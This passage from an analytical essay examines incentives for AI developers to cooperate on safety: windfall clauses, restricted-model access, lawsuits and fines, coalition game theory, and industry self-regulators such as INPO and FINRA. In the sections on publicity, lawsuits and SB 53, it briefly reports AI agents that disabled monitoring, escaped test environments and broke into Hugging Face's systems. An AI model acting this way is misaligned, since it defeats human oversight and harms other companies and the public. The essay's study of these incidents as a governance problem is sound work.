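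The bargain also reduces the number of racers without limiting the leader's speed, though a leader with no rival has less reason to hurry. No frontier developer has offered such a bargain. OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the opposite promise, to help a rival that is ahead.

### Sharing the profits in advance

Developers would have less reason to rush if the winner had already promised to give away part of its profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit to donating part of any extremely large profits they earn. They would make this commitment well before any company has a serious prospect of earning such profits. The obligation works like an income tax, but its brackets depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

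Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
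| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away just under 10 per cent of its profit. Signing is cheap because such profits are unlikely. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning them, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate an expected cost of $649 million in present value, using a discount rate of about 10 per cent a year. (A rate of exactly 10 per cent gives about $1 billion.) By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave $414 million in that year alone. The low expected cost also makes the commitment easier to justify under American company law, where managers must act in the company's interest but a commitment is judged by its value when they made it.

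O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the windfall clause to spread wealth and support people who lose their jobs to automation. *Democratising AI* (2023) also treats the clause as a way to distribute wealth, a middle way between philanthropy, which is unreliable, and taxes, which may not capture enough of a monopolist's profits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) examine the clause's effect on safety by adding it to Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race.

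In that race, companies cut safety because winning is worth more than losing. A donation narrows the difference because it benefits winner and losers alike. If each company values a donated dollar at *v* dollars of its own and all of them pledge the whole prize, each gets *v* whoever wins and has no reason to cut safety. With two companies, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 and public capabilities, each expects a payoff of 0.58 without the clause, so each gains by joining if *v* is above 0.58. With five companies and *e* = 1, the race is so dangerous that each expects only 0.07 without the clause, so even a company that values a donated dollar at 10 cents gains by joining. As Bova and colleagues stress, companies gain most from the clause when the race is most dangerous.

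A company that discovers it is leading might want to back out, or may want a smaller pledge than the one it signed, but in most cases it still prefers the clause to none. In the earlier example, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1 faces a 70 per cent chance of disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.3. If *v* = 0.5, a pledge of 82 per cent of the prize is enough to make full safety its best choice, and its expected payoff rises to 0.59.

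O'Keefe and colleagues' rates are too low to have much effect on racing. In the race with five companies, again with *v* = 0.5, a pledge of 10 per cent lowers the risk of disaster only from 67 to 66 per cent. A pledge of half the prize lowers it to 54 per cent. Companies would also have to value the donations. Letting companies influence where the money goes would raise *v*, but the public might then see the fund as serving them.

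Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. This protects signatories from rivals that keep all their profits, but it lets a single company block the scheme. Enforcement is even harder, because a company that earns enough to owe the money might also be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Careful drafting could close accounting loopholes, but O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the clause alone cannot stop a company from openly breaking the agreement.

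Another objection is that governments should tax windfall profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but reply that the clause needs the consent of a few companies rather than a political majority, and that it can send money abroad, which most taxes do not. A tax would, however, bind companies that refuse to sign the clause.

### Access to restricted models

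Developers can also reward others with early access to a model. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Google, a rival frontier developer, among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could.

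Within about two months, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), new members must meet its security requirements, and all of them run software whose failure could be catastrophic. The project therefore rewards good security, but not restraint in developing AI. Anthropic could encourage restraint by, for example, giving rivals access only if they admit embedded evaluators.

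Such a reward would probably be too small to keep a frontier developer out of a race. The free use averages about $2 million for each of the roughly 50 initial partners. Access itself can be worth much more to a company with undiscovered flaws, but that value falls as other developers catch up. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so Anthropic would have to renew the reward with each new model.

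The company that grants access also benefits from it. Anthropic decides who joins, and partners that have used up their free credits become paying customers. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* adds that rivals which set common safety thresholds can influence whether a competitor's model passes them. The arrangement also raises antitrust questions. The project does help outsiders when partners repair widely used open-source software, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. That would answer the objection better than adding members would, but in October Anthropic moved the partners into another access programme that it runs.

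### Recruits and customers

Amodei's race to the top relies on outsiders to reward careful companies. Some recruits tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic, and Amodei thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Good researchers are scarce, so losing them could matter more to a developer than a modest fine.

The evidence is Amodei's own account, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. Also, recruits and customers can reward only the practices they can see. A published safety policy may attract them even if the company doesn't follow it, and few outsiders would notice if the company shortened its internal tests.

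Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company the most influence over others but also accelerates the field. He replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Those sacrifices reduce the acceleration, but what remains could still outweigh the gain in safety.

### Penalties in use and penalties on paper

| Penalty | Who applies it | What triggers it | Position in December 2026 |
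|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Journalists, officials, employees | An accident or broken promise that becomes known | In use |
| State lawsuits | Attorneys general | Misleading safety claims, danger to the public | California and Florida are suing OpenAI |
| Federal consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive conduct | Investigation under way |
| State fines | Attorneys general | Missing reports, false statements | Available in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
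| Loss of customers' access to a model | US government | An export control order | Used against Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Exclusion from shared information | Other developers | Breach of the group's rules | Proposed |
| Loss of chips or computing power | Suppliers, governments | Breach of a safety standard | Proposed |
| Worse insurance terms | Insurers | Poor safety practices | Proposed |

Publicity is the easiest of these penalties to apply. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The company had its own reasons to fix the problem, so it is hard to tell how much public criticism contributed to these promises.

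Publicity can also penalise developers for being candid. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta cited the company's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer that expects such treatment has a reason to publish less about its failures. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

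### Lawsuits over broken promises

A developer that publicly promises a safety test and then skips it may have deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, so breaking even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The White House accord of September 2026 depends on this indirect enforcement. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Trump called it "morally" binding.

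The day after companies signed the accord, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. Constantin (2026), in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*, reports that the agency could also compel executives to testify and quotes the official line as "We're not telling them to stop". Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. The FTC is therefore better placed to punish companies for breaking promises than for running dangerous experiments.

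Penalties can be large, but they usually come late. The FTC generally responds to a company's first deception by obtaining an order, and fines follow if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, about 9 per cent of its previous year's revenue, over breaches of a 2012 privacy order. A seven-year delay is too long to deter a company that expects the AI race to end sooner. The law covers only claims that matter to consumers, so it may not cover a promise to rivals to slow down training.

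States have moved faster. California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the attack, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of assuring the public that it tightly controlled its experiments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

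Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. Taking the profits is a well-designed penalty in theory, because it removes exactly what the company gained by defecting. But a court would struggle to calculate the profit from a poorly supervised experiment, whose main benefit may be a better model a year later.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June over ChatGPT. The state's attorney general alleges that they put speed to market ahead of users' safety while falsely assuring users that the product was safe. The state seeks damages, the surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If each misled user counted as one violation, the maximum for 100,000 users would be $1 billion.

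Penalties for broken promises can lead companies to promise less, since a developer that publishes no safety policy cannot be penalized for breaking one. State laws that require developers to publish a safety policy limit their ability to avoid penalties this way.

### Fines under state AI laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also follow the plan, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish required documents or report a serious incident, or makes materially false statements about its compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency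 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act sets the same maximum for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

These fines are tiny compared with the revenues of the companies they cover. For a developer just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. Suppose such a company breaks its own safety plan to release a model a week early, and this raises its revenue for that week by 1 per cent, or about $10 million. With an even chance of getting caught, the expected fine for one violation is $500,000, so the release would have to count as about 20 violations for the expected fines to cancel the gain.

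The fines may still be large enough to make companies publish documents, which costs little. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the main purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. The fines are less likely to make companies report incidents, because a report may lead to bad publicity and lawsuits that cost far more than $1 million. A company that thinks it can keep an accident secret may prefer to risk the fine. Higher fines for concealment, or lighter penalties for companies that report promptly, would reduce the temptation to hide accidents.

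SB 53's definition of an incident also has gaps. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, so an escape that only damages or exposes another company's systems might fall outside that category. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other companies' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack began during such an evaluation.

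A company that writes its own plan can make it vague. Because the law requires each large developer to follow the plan it wrote, the developer that promises the least is the least likely to violate its plan. A common minimum standard would remove this advantage.

### Cutting a developer off

A government can do far more damage to a company by stopping its sales than by fining it. In June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to make Anthropic suspend all access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company later restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, with the government's approval. The order shows that a government can act within weeks of a model's release, although it did not enforce any agreement between developers and it also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong.

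Loss of computing power would be harsher still, because a developer without chips cannot train at all. It is the only penalty here that would clearly outweigh the gain from skipping safety work. Cloud companies could apply it by contract, but Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic, so each would damage its own investment by cutting that developer off. Each might be quicker to act against a competitor of the developer it has invested in. American limits on chip sales to China already deny computing power to developers, but they depend on where a company is based, so they give Chinese developers no reason to be more careful.

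Developers could also stop sharing safety information with a careless rival. They would lose little by doing so, but the rival would lose only warnings and test methods, which matter less to it than being ahead. This may even increase the danger, because the company most likely to cause an accident would no longer hear about accidents elsewhere. Withholding commercial benefits instead, such as early access to a restricted model, would avoid that problem.

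Insurers could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. This would reward precautions even when no accident had occurred, provided that the law or major customers required developers to carry insurance. But insurers have few past accidents on which to base prices. They also cap what they pay out, so premiums would reflect ordinary losses, such as those from a data breach, much better than catastrophic ones.

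## How coalitions form and why some developers stay out

Most of these penalties fall on developers that break a law or a promise, so a developer can avoid many of them by promising nothing. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus, 2008) distinguishes this kind of free riding, staying out of an agreement, from joining and then cheating. Economists have mainly used cartels and environmental treaties to study why firms and countries stay out.

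### Why small coalitions are stable

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, analyse a cartel whose members produce less to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell as much as they like at the higher price, so they earn more than the members do. Every member therefore seems to have a reason to leave. But each departure lowers the price, and in a small cartel the lower price can cost the departing firm more than it gains from the extra sales.

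A stable coalition is a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a stable cartel always exists if the number of firms is finite. In their worked example, the stable cartel has three members whenever there are more than three firms. With ten firms, by their formulas, members earn 2.3 per cent more profit than they would without a cartel, and outsiders earn 4.7 per cent more.

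*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) applies the same test to treaties. Suppose each of ten AI developers can give up 3.5 units of payoff to take a precaution that gives every developer, itself included, 1 unit. A developer that acts alone loses 2.5 units. Members of a coalition decide together to do whatever is best for the group. If *k* members take the precaution, each member earns *k* − 3.5 and each outsider earns *k*.

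| Members | Each member | Each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (they would lose 0.5 each, so they do nothing) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

The stable coalition has four members. If one leaves, the other three stop taking the precaution, and the developer that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. If an outsider joins, its payoff falls from 4 to 1.5. In general, the stable size is the smallest whole number greater than the ratio of cost to benefit, which is 3.5 here.

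This rule has a discouraging consequence, which appears when the cost changes and the benefit stays at 1.

| Cost of the precaution | Stable size | Total with the stable coalition | Total if all ten join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All developers join a coalition only when joining achieves little. When the precaution costs little and cooperation would bring the most benefit, two members are enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so the other developers stay out and leave the work to them.

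Four is still the largest group that can sustain full cooperation when companies can retaliate against cheating. The earlier analysis of repeated games assumed that companies carry out their threats, but Barrett asks whether they would still want to after someone had cheated. If all ten developers have been cooperating and one cheats for a month, the other nine are supposed to punish it by dropping their own precautions while it makes amends. Each of the nine would get 1 that month by punishing and 6.5 by forgiving, so they would agree to forgive. In a group of four, each of the other three would get 1 by punishing and 0.5 by forgiving, so the threat is credible.

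Other models also predict small coalitions. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* and report a typical size of two or three countries without added incentives. Yet the average environmental agreement has 25 members, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Actual agreements are larger partly because many require little of their members. Finus points out that almost every country signed the 1992 climate convention, which set no specific limits, while only 38 accepted emission ceilings in the Kyoto Protocol five years later.

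Foresight may explain some of the larger coalitions. A member of an eight-developer coalition earns 4.5, and would earn 7 if it left and the other seven stayed. But a coalition of seven is not stable. More members would leave until only four remained, and the first developer to leave would then earn only 4. A developer that expects this stays, so eight is also a stable size if all the members think ahead.

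### Terms that make a coalition larger

**Minimum participation.** The agreement could include a clause that it takes effect only if all ten developers sign. Each developer would then get 6.5 by signing and 0 by refusing, so signing is the better choice. But if one refuses, the other nine can still earn 5.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead, and a developer that expects them to do so will hold out for a payoff of 9. In Barrett's model, the only minimum that members would enforce is four, because the three left after a refusal would do nothing. He notes that most treaties have more parties than their minimum, and suggests that the clause mainly helps countries coordinate. For AI, a minimum would therefore help companies that want to slow down but are afraid to go first, but it would not bring in a company that prefers to free-ride.

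**Benefits for members.** A developer that joins an active coalition pays 3.5 for its precaution and gets 1 back from it, a net loss of 2.5. A benefit worth more than 2.5, reserved for members that take the precaution, would therefore bring everyone in. A smaller benefit can lower the total. If early access to a restricted model is worth 2, the precaution effectively costs a member only 1.5, so two members are enough to sustain the coalition, and the total falls from 26 to 17.

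**Penalties on outsiders.** A fixed penalty above 2.5 also makes joining worthwhile. A more realistic penalty grows with the coalition, because each member can refuse to trade with outsiders. Suppose each member's refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.4 and leaves the member's own payoff unchanged. A coalition that starts with eight members then grows to ten, but one that starts with six shrinks to four. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, similarly find that linking trade to a common good produces, at best, a coordination game. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside it, and Barrett credits that threat with deterring free riders. But the protocol had an easier task than most treaties, because the benefits were so large that every industrial country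 would have wanted to ban the chemicals on its own.

**Payments and exit fees.** The four original members could pay a fifth developer to join, since it needs at least 2.5 and its precaution is worth 4 to them in total. But each of the four would then do better by leaving and letting the others pay. Grabisch and colleagues find that an exit fee can enlarge the stable coalition. In the ten-developer example, a fee above 2.5 would hold any group together once it had formed, but would give outsiders no reason to join.

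**Unequal members.** Suppose two of the ten developers have the most dangerous models, so that a precaution by either is worth 3 to each developer, while a precaution by any of the other eight is worth only 0.5. Each precaution still costs 3.5. The two leaders form a stable coalition. Each leader earns 2.5, and each of the other developers earns 6. The total is 53 out of a possible 65, so two members achieve more than four equal ones did. But inequality can also produce coalitions that are large and ineffective. In one model that Grabisch and colleagues review, large coalitions are stable only if they include countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from pollution, and those countries contribute little.

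Barrett warns against carelessly applying his results to companies, because courts can enforce a lawful contract between firms. A contract would help against members that cheat, but it cannot bind a company that never signed.

### Outsiders that catch up

In the climate case, an outsider enjoys cleaner air and avoids the cost. An AI developer that stays out of a slowdown also gains an advantage over its competitors. Suppose each outsider takes business worth 0.25 from each developer that slows down. Four members would now lose 1 each, so the coalition needs a fifth. With five members, each member earns 0.25 and each outsider earns 6.25. The penalty needed to bring an outsider in nearly doubles, from 2.5 to 4.75. Climate treaties have a milder version of this problem when polluting industries move to countries outside the agreement.

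But followers also learn from leaders, so a follower slows down somewhat when the leader stops producing discoveries to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Both figures are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. They imply that the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's work. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

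The leader's safety margin also shrinks during a pause, because both sides keep adding computing power. In Gan's example, a follower that broke a joint pause after 24 months would catch up in less than six months. That would leave the leader less time to notice and respond, so it would need more expensive monitoring to deter cheating. With Gan's figures, the agreement is no longer worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, or after about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

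Slowing only the leader can increase the danger for everyone. Gan finds this effect for a monthly ceiling on risk and for a delay before new models may help with research, even though both rules lower the risk from the leader's own models. Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait is an example of such a delay. Both rules slow the leader mostly late in the race, when a follower can catch up and have highly capable models of its own.

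Open models currently trail closed ones by only months. On 3 December 2026, the best model with downloadable weights was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These figures compare released models, so they may understate the lead of a company that hasn't released its best models.

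A developer three months behind could catch up during a single 90-day wait if it maintained its pace. It would probably take longer if it relied heavily on the leaders' discoveries. Either way, a coalition of American companies could not safely take the extra year or two that Amodei wants without some restraint in China.

### The reasons developers give

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The company argues that no private or public body should govern AI safety and that each developer should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Jensen Huang, who leads the chipmaker Nvidia, calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves and worries that regulation would slow innovation.

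These arguments would suit a free rider, but a company that thought the danger small could also make them sincerely. In the ten-developer example, a company that values each precaution at 0.2 instead of 1 loses 3.3 by joining, so it would need a larger reward or penalty to join. Evidence about the danger might persuade such a company, but it would not persuade one that already accepts the danger and expects others to deal with it.

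Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects for a different reason. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, he argues that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. An AI company that stays out of a coalition may still have to follow its standards if they become law or a condition of sale, whereas a country that stays out of a climate treaty escapes its obligations. Gomez may therefore be resisting rules he would have no part in writing rather than trying to free ride. Giving smaller companies a vote, or exempting models below a certain capability, would answer much of his objection.

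Membership rules offer a partial test of such complaints. Finus distinguishes open membership, where anyone may join, from exclusive membership, where existing members decide. In the ten-developer example, each new member gives every existing member a further 1, so no member has a reason to turn applicants away. A safety coalition that excludes willing competitors may be protecting confidential information or a commercial advantage.

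Meta and Nvidia did join a less demanding agreement, the White House accord, which both signed at a meeting in September 2026. Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. The accord calls for internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

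Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Meta's signature fits the pattern Finus saw in climate treaties, where a declaration without specific limits drew far more signatures than emission ceilings did. Using the race model described earlier, Gan concludes that the accord would not slow development, because each company would still gain as much from moving fast. In that model, safety rules alone can still help. Raising every company's safety work from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the companies race faster in response. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers it to about 4 per cent.

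### Starting with a few leaders or with everyone

Formal models of AI agreements from 2025 and 2026 mostly have two players, so they explain when a pair will cooperate better than who else will join. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, for example, calculates how bad the outcomes of a race must be before two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also considers two states or blocs, and looks for the agreement under which defecting first raises a party's chance of winning the least. Outsiders also affect the chance of winning, since a third developer close behind could win the race while both members kept the agreement.

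The argument for starting with a small coalition is that few developers are at the frontier. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that climate talks would do better with only the twenty or so largest emitters, even if they split into two or three competing treaties. AI capability is even more concentrated than emissions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so an outsider that is far behind adds no danger for now. Askell and colleagues argue that a developer with a larger lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

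A coalition can also be too small. Gan calculates how rivals react when one company slows down slightly. With three companies, rivals slow down too if the prize for winning the race is worth more than three times what each company keeps whether or not it wins. With five companies, the prize must be worth more than 15 times that amount. Below these thresholds, rivals speed up. A single cautious company in a crowded industry could therefore make its competitors speed up, which is a reason to start a coalition with several leading companies at once.

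A coalition that included everyone from the start would leave no outsiders to catch up, but there is little sign that all governments would join. In a 2025 survey of 40 countries, only six had signed all five of the main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026). An agreement to limit training would require much more of governments than a declaration does.

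A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), builds a coalition around the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. This is the most promising starting point for a real slowdown because it includes the followers most likely to catch up, but it is hard to negotiate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states' incentives to sign may depend heavily on the gap between the leader and the next state. A narrow gap makes the leader reluctant to stop alone but gives it more reason to want the follower in the agreement.

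American companies could begin without China by agreeing on testing and security, perhaps through the planned standards body, and would lose little of their lead. But their lead over the nearest outsider would limit how long they could keep to a shared cap on development speed. With a lead of about three months, they would need to start negotiating with Chinese developers before slowing down.

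## Industry bodies that set and police common standards

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan would be a self-regulatory organisation, which is run or funded by an industry and writes and enforces rules for its members. Companies accept such bodies partly because they want assurance that their rivals follow the same rules, and partly because self-regulation may help them avoid stricter government rules, even if the body only looks strict.

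### Rules, inspections and the cost of leaving

Suppose an industry body requires every member to test a new model for 30 days before release. A committee drafts the rule and the board adopts it. Members then report on their tests, and inspectors compare the reports with the companies' records. If a company has skipped the tests, a panel hears the case and can warn, fine or expel the company, or publicise the breach. Members' fees pay for the work. A government agency may also approve the rules, hear appeals and inspect the body.

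A voluntary body can punish only so much. A member can usually resign instead of paying a fine, so the worst the body can do is take away whatever membership is worth. Let *V* be that value, *q* the probability that inspectors catch a breach and *g* a member's gain from breaking the rule. The rule deters a breach if

*qV* > *g*.

In the earlier example with ten developers, a member that secretly drops its precaution saves 3.5 but loses the 1 it would have got back, so its net gain, *g*, is 2.5. To deter this, membership has to be worth more than 5 if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and more than 25 if they catch one in ten.

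Three older American bodies differ in how well they inspect and in how much it costs a company to leave.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Stockbroking |
| Members | Companies in the main trade association | Every operator of a nuclear power plant | Nearly every broker that deals with the public |
| Rule writing | The trade association | INPO, with experts from the industry | FINRA, with government approval |
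| Inspection | Members assess themselves | Team visits about every two years | Regular examinations and market surveillance |
| Disclosure | General progress reports | Ratings stay within the industry | Disciplinary actions are public |
| Discipline | None in practice | Low ratings, pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| Funding | Members | Members | Mostly members |
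| Outside supervision | None of the programme itself | A federal regulator licenses the plants | A federal regulator supervises FINRA |

### Codes without inspection

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation worldwide. Canadian producers launched the Responsible Care program the following year, and the American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and the transport of chemicals. But they graded their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that made little.

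Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American plants had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government whether or not their owners had joined, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

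Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison does not prove that joining made them worse. Those in dirtier parts of the industry were more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a good reputation. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.

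In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists found a better result for accidents, estimating that membership prevented about three a year for every 100 plants. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, AI companies may follow unenforced standards that protect their own systems and customers, and neglect those that mainly protect everyone else.

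Enforcement can also change who joins. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) and found that a forestry programme that had expelled members attracted cleaner companies, whereas Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones. The chemical association later required its members to be certified by outside auditors.

### Peers, insurers and a regulator

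American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body, after Three Mile Island, fearing that one more serious accident anywhere would close all their plants. The law also gives them a financial stake in one another's safety, because every operator must help pay the damages after a large accident, and its share can exceed $100 million per reactor.

About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose own plants are at risk. The industry's mutual insurer uses the grades when it sets premiums.

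Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes a case that shows the limits of this pressure. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. After the shutdown, INPO wrote to the company's directors blaming senior management, and the two top executives soon left.

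Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules after 1979, and their effects are hard to separate. Inspections also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

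INPO also had an advantage that AI companies lack. In its early years most utilities were regional monopolies, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant was not inspecting a competitor. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things of great commercial value.

### A private regulator under public supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

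Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades shares for the public to belong to FINRA. Expulsion therefore ends a firm's business, which makes *V* enormous and lets FINRA collect large fines. In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million.

Supervision matters because a self-regulator can side with its members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the dealers' self-regulator, FINRA's predecessor, for failing to police them. The self-regulator agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement.

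The law may also require government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably forbids a private body from putting a company out of business without government review. An AI standards body could face the same objection if developers legally needed its approval to release a model.

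The two bodies that did better than Responsible Care sent in inspectors, covered almost the whole industry and had the backing of a government agency that could close a business. Three cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, but Peach Bottom suggests that inspection achieves much less without a serious penalty behind it. Funding alone does not explain why Responsible Care did worse, since industry paid for all three bodies, and neither does secrecy, since INPO's grades are also secret.

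### Sharing warnings and testing each other's models

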